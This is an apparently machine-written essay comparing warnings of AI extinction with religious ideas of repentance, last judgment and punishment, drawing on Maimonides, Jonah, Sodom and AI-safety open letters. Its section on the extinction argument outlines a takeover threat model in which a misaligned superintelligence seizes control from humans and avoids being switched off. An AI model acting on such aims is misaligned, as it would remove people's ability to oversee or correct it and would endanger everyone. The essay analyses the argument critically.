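# Repentance, judgment and punishment in warnings of AI extinction

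## What repentance, final judgment and AI extinction mean

Some researchers and executives warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human unless its developers stop. They are concerned about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. Several of the best-known people giving this warning helped build the field. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2023, after he left Google. That year Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped lead an open letter that asked the most powerful AI laboratories to immediately pause their training runs. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to the Associated Press article *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025).

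Fauria likens Hinton to a prophet, and critics, theologians and scholars of religion have made similar comparisons. They have compared the demand to stop with a call to repent, like the one that most readers find in the story of Jonah and Nineveh, and the predicted catastrophe with a last judgment. They have compared hell with the punishment in Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. They have also compared AI developers with the builders of Babel, whom God, on the usual reading, punished for hubris. In modern use, hubris means overreaching pride that brings its own downfall; the ancient Greek sense was narrower. These comparisons are hard to assess when people use the words loosely. People say "repent" to mean anything from feeling sorry to changing a policy, and they call any large enough disaster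 "judgment day".

### Repentance

Repentance has five parts: acknowledging a wrong, regretting it, stopping it, repairing it, and doing so before someone who suffered the wrong or can forgive it. All five are in the treatise on repentance by Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish jurist and philosopher.

Maimonides puts confession first in his account of repentance in *Mishneh Torah, Repentance* (cited here in an abridged English version of 2024). The sinner must confess aloud and name the deed, as Moses did when he told God that the people had made an idol of gold. The sinner must also say that he is sorry for the deed and embarrassed by it, and promise never to repeat it. The confession achieves nothing unless he has really decided to stop. Maimonides compares a person who confesses but means to go on sinning to someone who steps into a ritual bath still holding a dead lizard, a source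 of impurity.

He also describes a higher grade, complete repentance, in which the sinner meets the same temptation again, with the same opportunity and the same strength, and abstains only because he has repented, not out of fear. The notes in *Teshuvah Chapter 2* (*teshuvah* is the Hebrew for repentance, literally "return") give two readings of "fear" here, fear of other people or fear of punishment by God. On the stricter reading, someone who stops only because he expects to suffer for it has not repented completely. This matters for AI because those who ask developers to stop usually appeal to the fear of death.

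Repair and confession depend on each other. A man who damages a colleague's property and pays for it has not atoned until he also confesses and resolves never to do it again. The annotators cite *Sefer HaChinuch*, a medieval book on the commandments, for the rule that a thief's confession is useless until he makes restitution.

Repentance and the Day of Atonement settle only offences against God. Someone who has injured, cursed or robbed another person must also appease that person. If the victim refuses, the offender returns with three friends, up to three times, after which a victim who still withholds forgiveness becomes the sinner. Maimonides adds in *The Laws of Repentance* (a fuller translation of the same treatise) that if the victim has died, the offender takes ten people to the grave, confesses there and pays what he owes to the heirs, or leaves the money with a court if he can find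 none. An act that killed everyone would leave no one to appease, no heirs and no court. A developer who wanted to repent of it would have to do so in advance, and he would be repenting of endangering people, since he would not yet have killed them.

Of the five parts of repentance, only the presence of someone who can forgive or relent separates it from ordinary prudence. A driver who sees that the road ends at a cliff and brakes has recognised a mistake and ceased it, perhaps with regret. He is safe because he stopped, and nobody had to forgive him. Repentance averts harm by changing what a victim or judge decides to do. The annotators report a Talmudic teaching that a whole community's repentance can annul a heavenly decree even after God has sealed it.

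Christian usage puts more weight on a change of mind. The New Testament noun is *metanoia*, from Greek words for "after" and "think". Bill Mounce's dictionary entry *μετάνοια* defines it as "a change of mode of thought and feeling" and lists 22 occurrences. John the Baptist preaches "a baptism of repentance for the forgiveness of sins", which implies someone who forgives. He also demands fruits worthy of repentance, and Paul asks for works worthy of it. Both demands are close to repair, but neither specifies restitution. Regret is close to metanoia but distinct from it. Paul tells the Corinthians he is glad that their sadness led to repentance, and he contrasts it with a worldly sadness that produces death. Greek also had a verb, *metamelomai*, for remorse that need not involve a change of heart, and Matthew uses it of Judas, according to the Easton's Bible Dictionary entry on Bible Gateway.

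Perić (2020) goes further in *The Term μετάνοια in the Old and New Testament*, arguing that metanoia always means a change of the whole person, bound up with faith in God, and never a psychological act of regret over particular deeds. He cites Tertullian, an early Latin Christian writer, who observed that the Greek word came from a change of mind, not the confession of a fault. If Perić is right, the ideas of admission and regret come more from the Latin Bible, where Jerome translated the command to repent as "do penance", than from the Greek. Paul's remark about sadness fits either view, since sadness could produce repentance without being part of it. The five-part list is still more practical for a comparison with AI warnings, because a reader can check whether a text admits a wrong or proposes a repair but can hardly tell whether it shows a transformed mind.

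Scholars also disagree about how old the notion is. David Lambert, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, says readers see the older scriptures through a "penitential lens". In an interview for the Bart Ehrman Blog, *Is Repentance a Biblical Idea?*, he argues that an Israelite who fasted was making himself the kind of afflicted person to whom God responds, not expressing sorrow for sin. On his account, the Hebrew phrase for turning away from sin usually meant physically giving something up, such as idols or stolen goods. How one felt about one's past became central only in the Hellenistic period, when Jews lived under Greek and then Roman rule. Joel Kaminsky argues in a symposium on Lambert's book, Syndicate's *How Repentance Became Biblical*, that repentance is the right category for many of the texts Lambert relies on. Whoever is right about those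 texts, a religious demand to stop doing something can differ from a demand to repent of it. A demand on AI developers could match the older turning away and still not include all five parts.

### Final judgment and moral reckoning

A final judgment is an end-time event in which a judge applies a moral standard to a record of deeds and sorts people to different fates. Most medieval Christians saw the version from the closing chapters of the New Testament in stone or paint as they entered their churches, as Washington State University's *The Last Judgment* explains. *Chapter 20* of Revelation, in the annotated Bible published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), describes a vision of someone on a large white throne, from whom earth and sky flee. The dead, great and lowly, stand before him, and he judges each person by the deeds recorded in open scrolls. Anyone whose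 name is missing from another scroll, the book of life, goes into a pool of fire.

Other scriptures have the same marks in varying strength.

| Text | Judge | Moral standard | Record of deeds | Different fates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel 12 | God, by implication | Insight and justice, against wickedness | A book of names; no list of deeds | Everlasting life, or everlasting disgrace |
| Matthew 25 | The Son of Man, as king | Mercy to people in need | No book; the king recites the deeds | Eternal life, or eternal punishment |
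| Revelation 20 | The one on the white throne | Deeds, of kinds the scene leaves open | Scrolls, with the book of life | The pool of fire, or escape from it |
| Quran 99 | The Lord | Good and evil, to an atom's weight | The earth tells all, and people see their deeds | Separate groups; in commentary, Paradise or the Fire |

Daniel's vision is the least like a courtroom. Only "many" of the dead awake, and USCCB's *Daniel, Chapter 12* notes that this is not yet the universal resurrection of later belief. In Matthew the king separates the nations as a shepherd separates sheep from goats, according to whether they fed the hungry, clothed the naked and visited the prisoner. Scholars disagree about whether the "least brothers" in that scene are anyone who suffers or Christians in particular, and USCCB's *Matthew, Chapter 25* leans towards Christian missionaries. On either reading, the verdict surprises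 both groups, because neither knew that in helping or neglecting these people they had helped or neglected the judge.

In the Quran's short chapter on the last earthquake, given in English in Quranpedia's *Az-Zalzalah*, God inspires the earth to testify. People then come forward in separate groups to be shown their deeds, down to an atom's weight of good or evil. The chapter does not name their destinations, but commentators in Hadith Unlocked's *Sūrat Az-Zalzalah* add that those who take their book in the right hand go to Paradise and those who take it in the left go to the Fire. Another commentator, in Quran.is' *Surah Az-Zalzalah*, takes the evil to mean only evil the doer has not repented of. On this reading, repenting in time changes what will count against a person at the judgment.

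The feature of final judgment that all four scriptures share most firmly is moral sorting, which means giving people different fates according to what they deserve. The scale of an event doesn't make it a judgment. A comet that struck the earth would reach everybody, as Revelation's judge does, but it would involve no standard, record or verdict.

The phrase "end-time" in the definition also separates final judgment from judgments that recur. Maimonides teaches that God weighs each person's merits against their sins every New Year as well as at death, and weighs countries and the world in the same way. A person whose merits and sins are equal waits in suspense until the Day of Atonement, and lives if he repents. This yearly judgment has a judge, a standard, a record and fates, but it isn't final because it happens again every autumn. Maimonides concludes that everyone should regard the whole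 world as evenly balanced, so that one more sin could tip it into destruction.

Moral reckoning includes final judgment but is broader. It covers any occasion on which people must answer for what they did, whether before God, a court, the public or their own conscience. Fraud trials and parliamentary inquiries into collapsed bridges are moral reckonings. Hinton's remark to Fauria that he feels "somewhat responsible" is a reckoning with his own conscience. Hardly any moral reckonings are final judgments, so a writer who shows that AI developers will have to answer for their work has not shown that they face a final judgment.

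### The argument for AI extinction

People who expect AI to cause extinction differ on the details and in how confident they are, but most describe roughly the following chain of causes.

1. Companies continue frontier development, the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist, because competition rewards whoever gets ahead.
2. If they carry on long enough, they build a superintelligence. No law of nature is known that stops intelligence at the human level, and AI systems that do AI research may shorten the way.
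3. The superintelligence suffers from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want. Developers do not write a system's aims out line by line. They train it until its behaviour looks right, and behaviour that looks right in training is compatible with many aims, some of which part from human wishes once circumstances change.
4. The system acts on its aims, and people cannot stop it. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A system without the least hostility to humans therefore still has reason to take control from them, and its superior ability lets it succeed.
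5. Everyone dies, either because the system removes humans as an obstacle or because it uses up what they need in order to live.

Informed people dispute each of these premises, and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Fauria that many who talk of AI in such terms are "really detached from reality". The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest doubts compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 3 per cent.

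The argument depends on its first step, which people can change more directly than the others. Those who accept the rest therefore ask for a halt to frontier AI development, and this request, with its warning of death, reminds listeners of a preacher.

### Resemblance, function and descent

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, first noticed apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s. It reminded him of early Christianity, except that speakers "slide out God and slide in" some cosmic law that is supposed to deliver the same glorious future. Such a comparison may mean that an AI warning resembles a religious motif, that it serves the same purpose for its audience, or that it descends from the motif historically. Critics often shift between these meanings without saying so. Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

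To establish a resemblance between texts, a critic has to fix the features of the motif beforehand (the five parts of repentance, say), look for them in the warnings, and report which are missing as well as which are present. A control is also useful. If an engineer's letter about a failing dam has the same features, they are common to warnings in general and are not evidence of a resemblance to religion. Geraci's substitution of a cosmic law for God is a problem for the comparison with judgment. A cosmic law might end the world, but it cannot hold anyone to a moral standard, so replacing God may also remove the judge. His comparison fits hopeful visions of AI better, since he describes a promise of a new world and a glorious new body to live in there.

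Scholars use the term "implicit religion" for secular commitments that function as religious ones do. Anyone who applies it to AI warnings has to show what the warnings do for those who believe them, such as whether they provide a purpose or a fellowship. Interviews, surveys and long observation of these groups could show this, but reading the warnings could not. The evidence in Fauria's article is suggestive but thin. Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who expects humans to merge with AI, eventually answered yes when asked whether AI was his religion, and said that his thoughts about the future affect how he sees his own life. Kurzweil is an optimist, though, so his answer reveals little about people who expect AI to kill them. Geraci suggests that AI appeals to people in Silicon Valley because they have already put aside ordinary approaches to transcendence. A survey could test this by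 measuring whether unbelievers take up these hopes and fears more readily than churchgoers who know as much about the technology.

It is also difficult to say that warnings of AI extinction serve the same purpose as ancient apocalypses. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation, and these writings encouraged persecuted Jews and Christians with God's promise of a new world to come. An argument that ends with everyone's death contains no such promise. If its believers draw strength from it, that strength must come from something else, perhaps from working to prevent extinction.

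Showing that the motif in AI warnings descends from a religious tradition requires a chain of datable people and books connecting the two. Similarity is not enough, because people in danger may arrive at the same story independently. Open borrowing is the easiest link to prove. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, thinks it strange not to relate modern technology to the biblical tradition, and he has argued that AI could help to bring about the Antichrist. His example proves nothing about a computer scientist who never mentions scripture. Baker proposes a different source, the science fiction that technologists presumably read in their formative years. Both accounts could be true if the novelists themselves drew on the Bible, but each step would need its own proof.

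Lambert's study of repentance gives anyone attempting such a history a reason to be careful. He points out that in Genesis, Adam and Eve never repent and Noah never warns his generation about the Flood. Yet Jewish and Christian readers around the turn of the Common Era read repentance into these stories because they could not imagine them without it. A critic who has known about the Last Judgment since childhood may likewise read it into a paper on AI whose author was thinking about engineering failures.

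## Calls to halt AI development compared with calls to repent

### Jonah and Nineveh

The book of Jonah is the closest religious parallel to warnings about AI, because in it a whole city believes a prediction of its destruction, changes its conduct and survives.

God orders Jonah, an Israelite prophet, to go to Nineveh, a large Assyrian city, and cry out against its wickedness. Jonah boards a ship heading the other way. God sends a storm, the sailors throw Jonah overboard at his own request, and a huge fish swallows him and vomits him onto land three days later. God repeats the order, and Jonah obeys. His message, five words in Hebrew, is that Nineveh will be overthrown in forty days. He names no offence, demands nothing and mentions no way of escape.

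The Ninevites respond as if Jonah had done all of this. They believe God, fast and put on sackcloth. When the news reaches the king, he sits in ashes and orders the whole city, animals included, to fast and to turn from evil and violence. He hopes that God might relent. God sees that they have turned from evil and spares them.

Four of the five parts of repentance are in the story. The king admits that his people have done evil, the people stop, and they do so before a God who can relent. The sackcloth and ashes look like regret, although on Lambert's account fasting was a way of becoming the kind of sufferer God pities. Repair is missing from the biblical text, but the Babylonian Talmud adds it, teaching that a Ninevite who had built a stolen beam into his house would pull the house down to return it.

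Sefaria's *GodBots*, a Jewish study sheet on Jonah and AI, includes a translation of the end of Jonah's story. Jonah is furious that Nineveh has survived. He sits down outside the city, and God grows a plant to shade him and kills it the next day. God then asks why Jonah grieves for a plant he never tended, when Nineveh holds more than 120,000 people "who do not yet know their right hand from their left". The sheet doesn't compare Jonah with people who warn about AI. It also includes Maimonides' teaching that everyone is free to choose the good path or the evil one, and extracts from a 2023 essay about people who might obey a chatbot as if it were a god, so Jonah seems to be there because he refused an order.

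### What six texts on AI ask for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter that Tegmark helped to lead, asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It calls for a public, verifiable pause that includes every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories do not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety protocols for independent experts to audit, while other AI research continued. The letter cites technologies that society has already restrained, including human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous, as precedents.

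Most of the letter is about danger, but some phrases come close to blame. It says that the laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" and are not planning with the care that the field's own principles require, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk civilisation. Yet the signatories include themselves in the "we" of their main questions, which ask whether we should automate away all the jobs or develop minds that might replace us. Some of them, including the head of Stability AI and several researchers at DeepMind, were building advanced AI when they signed, but none of them confesses to anything in the letter.

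Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk from superintelligence. In TIME that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as methods improve, and track every chip sold. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He directs his appeal mostly at people outside the industry. Researchers believe that others will carry on if they quit, he writes, so the rest of humanity has to solve their collective action problem for them.

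He scorns the industry, calling its situation stupid and "an undignified way for Earth to die", and he cites the chief executive of Microsoft gloating that he had made Google dance. He ends by predicting that the dead will include children "who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong". This implies that somebody did do something wrong, but he doesn't say who. The only people he says ought to be ashamed are critics who described his call for an enforceable treaty as a call for violence.

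Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was also at the institute, repeated the demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty that shut AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". That measure of success does not depend on how developers feel about their past work.

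*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes in full the one-sentence statement on superintelligence of 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. They do not address the statement to anyone, though only governments could impose such a rule. The Future of Life Institute, which launched the statement, reported in a later newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures, but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

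In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter. They warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing such progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this is a request to prepare, and no one would have to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and "slightly vague".

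These employees build the systems, so if anyone has a wrong to confess, they do. Instead of confessing, they write that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's leaders as facing the same pressure. In a confession this would count as an excuse, but the employees give it as their reason for asking a government to act.

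Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to a change of mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that recent months have convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. He calls building AI too fast "reckless", but he also thinks that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and he says that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean halting. It also reports that he did not sign the 2023 letter because, he said, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. On his account, the facts have changed and his earlier decision was not a mistake, so he has changed his mind, in the sense that the Greek word *metanoia*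 suggests, without admitting a fault.

Later in 2026 the argument was about whether slowing AI development is enough. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the size of the risk depends on what AI's builders and governments choose to do. Jonah's story depends on a similar belief, that what people do can still affect whether a predicted disaster happens. Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

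Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he wants developers to resume, but as slowly as they can without losing. Maimonides' penitent cannot set such a condition, since he must resolve never to repeat the deed, whatever his neighbours do. Lifland's condition makes sense as strategy because he values a pause for what it achieves.

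The table scores each text on whether it alleges or admits a wrong and whether it calls for the other four parts of repentance. The row for Nineveh records what the city's people did.

| Text | A wrong | Regret | Stopping | Repair | Someone who can forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonah 3 | Yes | Yes, in outward signs | Yes | No | Yes, God |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Partly | No | Yes, for six months or more | Partly | No |
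| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | Partly | No | Yes, indefinitely | No | No |
| Treaty sought in the 2025 book | No | No | Yes, indefinitely | No | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Partly | No | Yes, until two conditions hold | No | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Partly | No | Partly, by slowing | No | No |

The 2023 letter gets half a mark for repair because it calls for developers to be liable for harm that AI causes. Amodei gets half a mark for naming a wrong because he calls a kind of conduct reckless without accusing anyone of it. A stricter or more lenient reader could score a few cells differently, but the columns for regret and forgiveness would hardly change. Stopping is the only column in which most of the texts match Nineveh, but an engineer who told the owners of a cracked dam to stop filling the reservoir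 would also match it, without calling on them to repent.

### Johnson's comparison and two religious responses

Russell Johnson, who helps direct the undergraduate religious studies programme at the University of Chicago Divinity School, compares the two kinds of warning in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He finds an "if" clause in both. In religious apocalypses at least some people escape if they are faithful, and in AI scenarios they escape if developers align the technology with human values. Prophets of destruction urge others to repent, he writes, while people who speculate about an AI apocalypse urge developers to deal with the alignment problem. He adds that the AI warnings make developers spend more on AI, which he thinks suits the industry.

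Johnson's description fits Amodei, who wants to use the extra time for alignment research. It fits the other texts less well. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted aligned systems, but they wanted a pause first. Yudkowsky attacks the attitude Johnson describes, and says that OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the alignment work should be enough to make any sensible person panic. People can be asked to solve a problem without having done anything wrong, so a request to solve alignment has little in common with a call to repent. Johnson could have made a stronger comparison with the demand to halt, since the king of Nineveh also ordered his people to stop.

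The "if" clause is a real resemblance, but in Jonah it comes from the king, not the prophet. Yudkowsky comes close to the king's "who knows" in the notes he added to his article. He expects everyone to die, but writes that if many people one day decided that they didn't want to, "maybe we wouldn't die". The king knows that his people will stop, since he has ordered it, and wonders whether God will relent, whereas Yudkowsky mostly doubts that people will stop. Mercy is not in question in his account, because the AI he describes neither loves nor hates anyone.

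Johnson also refers directly to Jonah, saying that, like the prophet, someone who predicts people's destruction may only make them more devoted. The Ninevites did turn towards the God who threatened them, but they also gave up the conduct that had brought the threat. Johnson's developers, by contrast, are drawn to the thing that threatens them and carry on building it.

The Book of Jonah and Yudkowsky's article also both appeal to the innocent. In Jonah, God is the judge, and he explains his mercy to the city by mentioning the 120,000 people there who can't tell right from left. Yudkowsky mentions children as a reason for adults to act, because the AI he expects would not spare them for being innocent.

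In September 2026, a writer for Aleteia, a Catholic website, responded to fears about AI with a literal call to turn to God, which is useful to compare with calls to halt AI development. The writer was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The writer agrees that people should do what they can to stop companies from building an AI that could target humans, but says they also need to trust that God controls history and turn to him, because they have a saviour who wants to save them from their sins. Instead, the writer says, they keep turning away and trying to save themselves through the works of their own hands. The article ends by telling readers to be saints today and not wait until tomorrow.

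This text alleges a wrong and asks people to give it up. It also names someone who can forgive them, which none of the AI texts in the table does. It does not explicitly ask for regret or repair, so even a plainly religious appeal can lack some of the five parts. It also differs from the AI texts in what obedience would achieve. A nurse who has never written code has as much reason to heed it as an AI researcher. If every reader did so, extinction would be no less likely, and the writer allows that AI may try to wipe humans out. The writer holds that the date of the world's end doesn't matter because salvation matters most. The people who call for a halt offer only one benefit, avoiding the catastrophe.

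Ted Peters, a Lutheran pastor and emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, signed the 2023 letter but does not combine the call to halt AI development with a call to repent. In Patheos' *AI Warning* (2023) he writes that "what we fear is not intelligence but rather sin". But the sinners he lists are people who would misuse AI, such as politicians who spread disinformation, hackers who drain bank accounts and terrorists looking for recruits. He does not include the laboratories for building it, and he thinks that people have a moral duty to advance technology for the common good. In Yudkowsky's account, by contrast, everyone could die without anyone being malicious.

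Peters's remedy is law, which he calls the only way to curb sin. Lutherans traditionally distinguish between using law to restrain bad conduct and using it to show people their sin and so move them to repent, and Peters asks for restraint. He recalls Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, whose master comes home just in time to stop the flood, and says we have no master sorcerer to help us. His warning, too, therefore includes no one who could forgive or relent.

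### Halts made for selfish reasons

A call to halt AI development differs from a call to repent because a halt averts the danger whatever the motive, while repentance must be sincere. An AI company might stop training its next model because its insurer has withdrawn cover, or because its directors want good publicity before they sell shares. Even if they regret nothing and would start again tomorrow if it were profitable, the model does not exist and cannot kill anyone as long as they really have stopped. Maimonides, however, holds that an insincere confession does not count.

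AI companies have already made small-scale halts without repenting. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. These measures restricted access to finished models and did not stop training, but they show that a company can stop something without thinking it wrong. Doubts about motives also matter less for a halt than for repentance. The commentator Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. If they were right, any repentance by Amodei would be insincere, but a slowdown would still give safety researchers more time.

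Sincerity does matter indirectly, because a company that stops for convenience may restart in secret. People who call for a halt address this risk through inspection. The 2023 signatories wanted a verifiable pause, and Yudkowsky wants governments to track chips. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, proposes outside evaluators with the kind of access that employees have, who could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Such an evaluator can't find out whether the engineers are sorry, but can find a hidden training run without knowing that.

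The book of Jonah raises a harder objection. The Ninevites repented because they were afraid of dying, which on the stricter reading of Maimonides is not complete repentance, and God spared them anyway. Resh Lakish, a third-century rabbi quoted in the Jerusalem Talmud, called their repentance fraudulent. If he was right, an insincere repentance succeeded. So Maimonides supports the rule that insincere repentance fails more firmly than the story does. And if Lambert is right that turning from sin once meant physically giving something up, a halt to AI development is closer to that older practice than to the later one.

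A driver can avoid going over a cliff by braking, but the Ninevites' fate depended on God, who could have destroyed the city after they stopped or spared it if they had not. In the argument that AI threatens extinction, the deaths would result from the conduct itself, without anyone deciding whether to punish.

### Abraham's bargain and the single holdout

Jonah's prediction uses the same Hebrew verb that Genesis uses for the overthrow of Sodom. In Genesis 18 God tells Abraham that he is going to see whether Sodom is as wicked as the outcry against it suggests. Abraham asks whether God would sweep away the righteous with the wicked if there were fifty righteous people in the city, and God says he would spare the whole city for their sake. Abraham lowers the number in steps to ten, and God agrees each time. The city evidently has fewer than ten, and God destroys it after angels lead out Abraham's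 nephew Lot with his wife and two daughters.

In Genesis, Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people are found there, so a few good people can protect everyone else. A halt to AI development needs every developer to take part, because any one who carries on could build the system that kills everyone, including those who stopped.

Suppose ten developers could each build a fatal system, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of stopping. The chance that all ten stop is about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each developer would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping. If one developer stopping were enough to save everyone, as a few righteous people could have saved Sodom, each would need only about a 26 per cent chance of stopping to make that 95 per cent likely.

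The chance that every developer stops depends heavily on how many there are. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, and only those two could build a fatal system in the near future, the chance that both stop is about 90 per cent. A halt by the leaders alone would also delay such a system, even if a slower rival eventually built one.

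The assumption that developers decide independently is also doubtful. The chance that all ten stop falls to 50 per cent in the worst case if one company's halt tempts another to seize the lead, and rises to 95 per cent if they all decide alike. This helps to explain why so many of these texts are aimed at governments, which can tie the companies' decisions together by treaty. Yudkowsky goes further. He thinks a plan that needs every country to volunteer is impossible, and wants a coalition willing to bomb the data centres of those that refuse. Bombing could stop a developer's work without the developer repenting.

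There are already holdouts. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all backed the proposal, but their support could not bind either government.

The story of Sodom gives only one side of the biblical picture. In the book of Joshua, a single soldier, Achan, steals goods that belong to God, and Israel loses a battle because of him. Maimonides likewise says that one sin could destroy an evenly balanced world. In these texts one offender can endanger a whole people, much as one AI developer could. But Maimonides also says that one good deed may save the world, whereas a company that stops its own training run does nothing to cancel out someone else's.

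### Risk without consent

The arguments about selfish halts and single holdouts show that halting and repenting avert disaster in different ways, but AI developers may still have something to repent of. Many of the people who call for a halt accuse developers of exposing everyone to a risk of death without asking them. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". In Hardin's account of the 2025 statement, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says that nobody developing these systems has been asking humanity "if this is OK". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who also signed, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous.

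The allegation does not depend on the disaster happening. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he passed. Developers who believe their work might kill everyone and continue without permission may likewise be doing wrong already. The Indian Express reported that Coxon put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and few people would let a stranger impose a far smaller risk on them alone.

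The October 2025 statement contains this idea in its second condition. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still opposed it, the prohibition would remain. A rule concerned only with safety would lapse at that point, so the signatories must think that public consent matters in its own right. Russell's description of the statement mentions only safety measures.

Defenders of the companies can reasonably answer that people impose small risks on one another all the time without asking, by driving or by flying aircraft over houses, so imposing a risk without consent cannot always be wrong. Whether it is wrong must depend on the size of the risk, its benefit and whether there was an alternative. Amodei uses the same considerations to argue for building AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in his view delay also has victims,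 who did not consent to it either. Whether the harm of delay outweighs the risk depends largely on how likely extinction is, which is disputed. A developer who sincerely thinks the chance is negligible may be mistaken without being guilty of gambling.

The other answer is that nobody can get the consent of eight billion people. Strong public support is a substitute, but the evidence of such support is limited. Hardin reports a poll commissioned for the launch in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigning for the prohibition ran the poll, which covered only the United States. Even a large majority in favour of building could not consent on behalf of the minority, or of the children Yudkowsky mentions.

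If the allegation is nevertheless true, it fills the first column of the table and makes it possible to fill the last, because the people whom developers have put at risk are alive and can forgive them. Developers could admit the wrong, express regret, stop, make amends by publishing what they know about the dangers or paying for safety research, and ask the public for pardon. Nobody asks for this in any of the six texts. No developer could appease every injured person individually, as Maimonides requires. A parliament or a public inquiry could hear the confession, but it is doubtful that either could forgive on behalf of people in other countries.

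## Regret, resignation and blame among those who build AI

Several people who helped to build AI have publicly expressed regret or left their jobs, though none of the texts that call for a halt includes a demand that developers confess. These moral reckonings come before any catastrophe, and most of these people are answering only to their own conscience.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who now wants an indefinite worldwide halt, spent his youth trying to bring about superintelligence as fast as he could. He described this in a series of blog posts in September 2008, calling his earlier selves "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001", as if they were other people.

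He reconstructs his first argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect what anyone should do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since humans have failed to find it, they should build a superintelligence to find it for them. If anyone objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he answered that either doing so was right or nothing was right, in which case the objection had no force. He later saw that he had assumed any mind that worked out what is right would feel bound to do it. The argument that AI could wipe out humanity depends on the opposite view, that a very capable system can pursue almost any aim.

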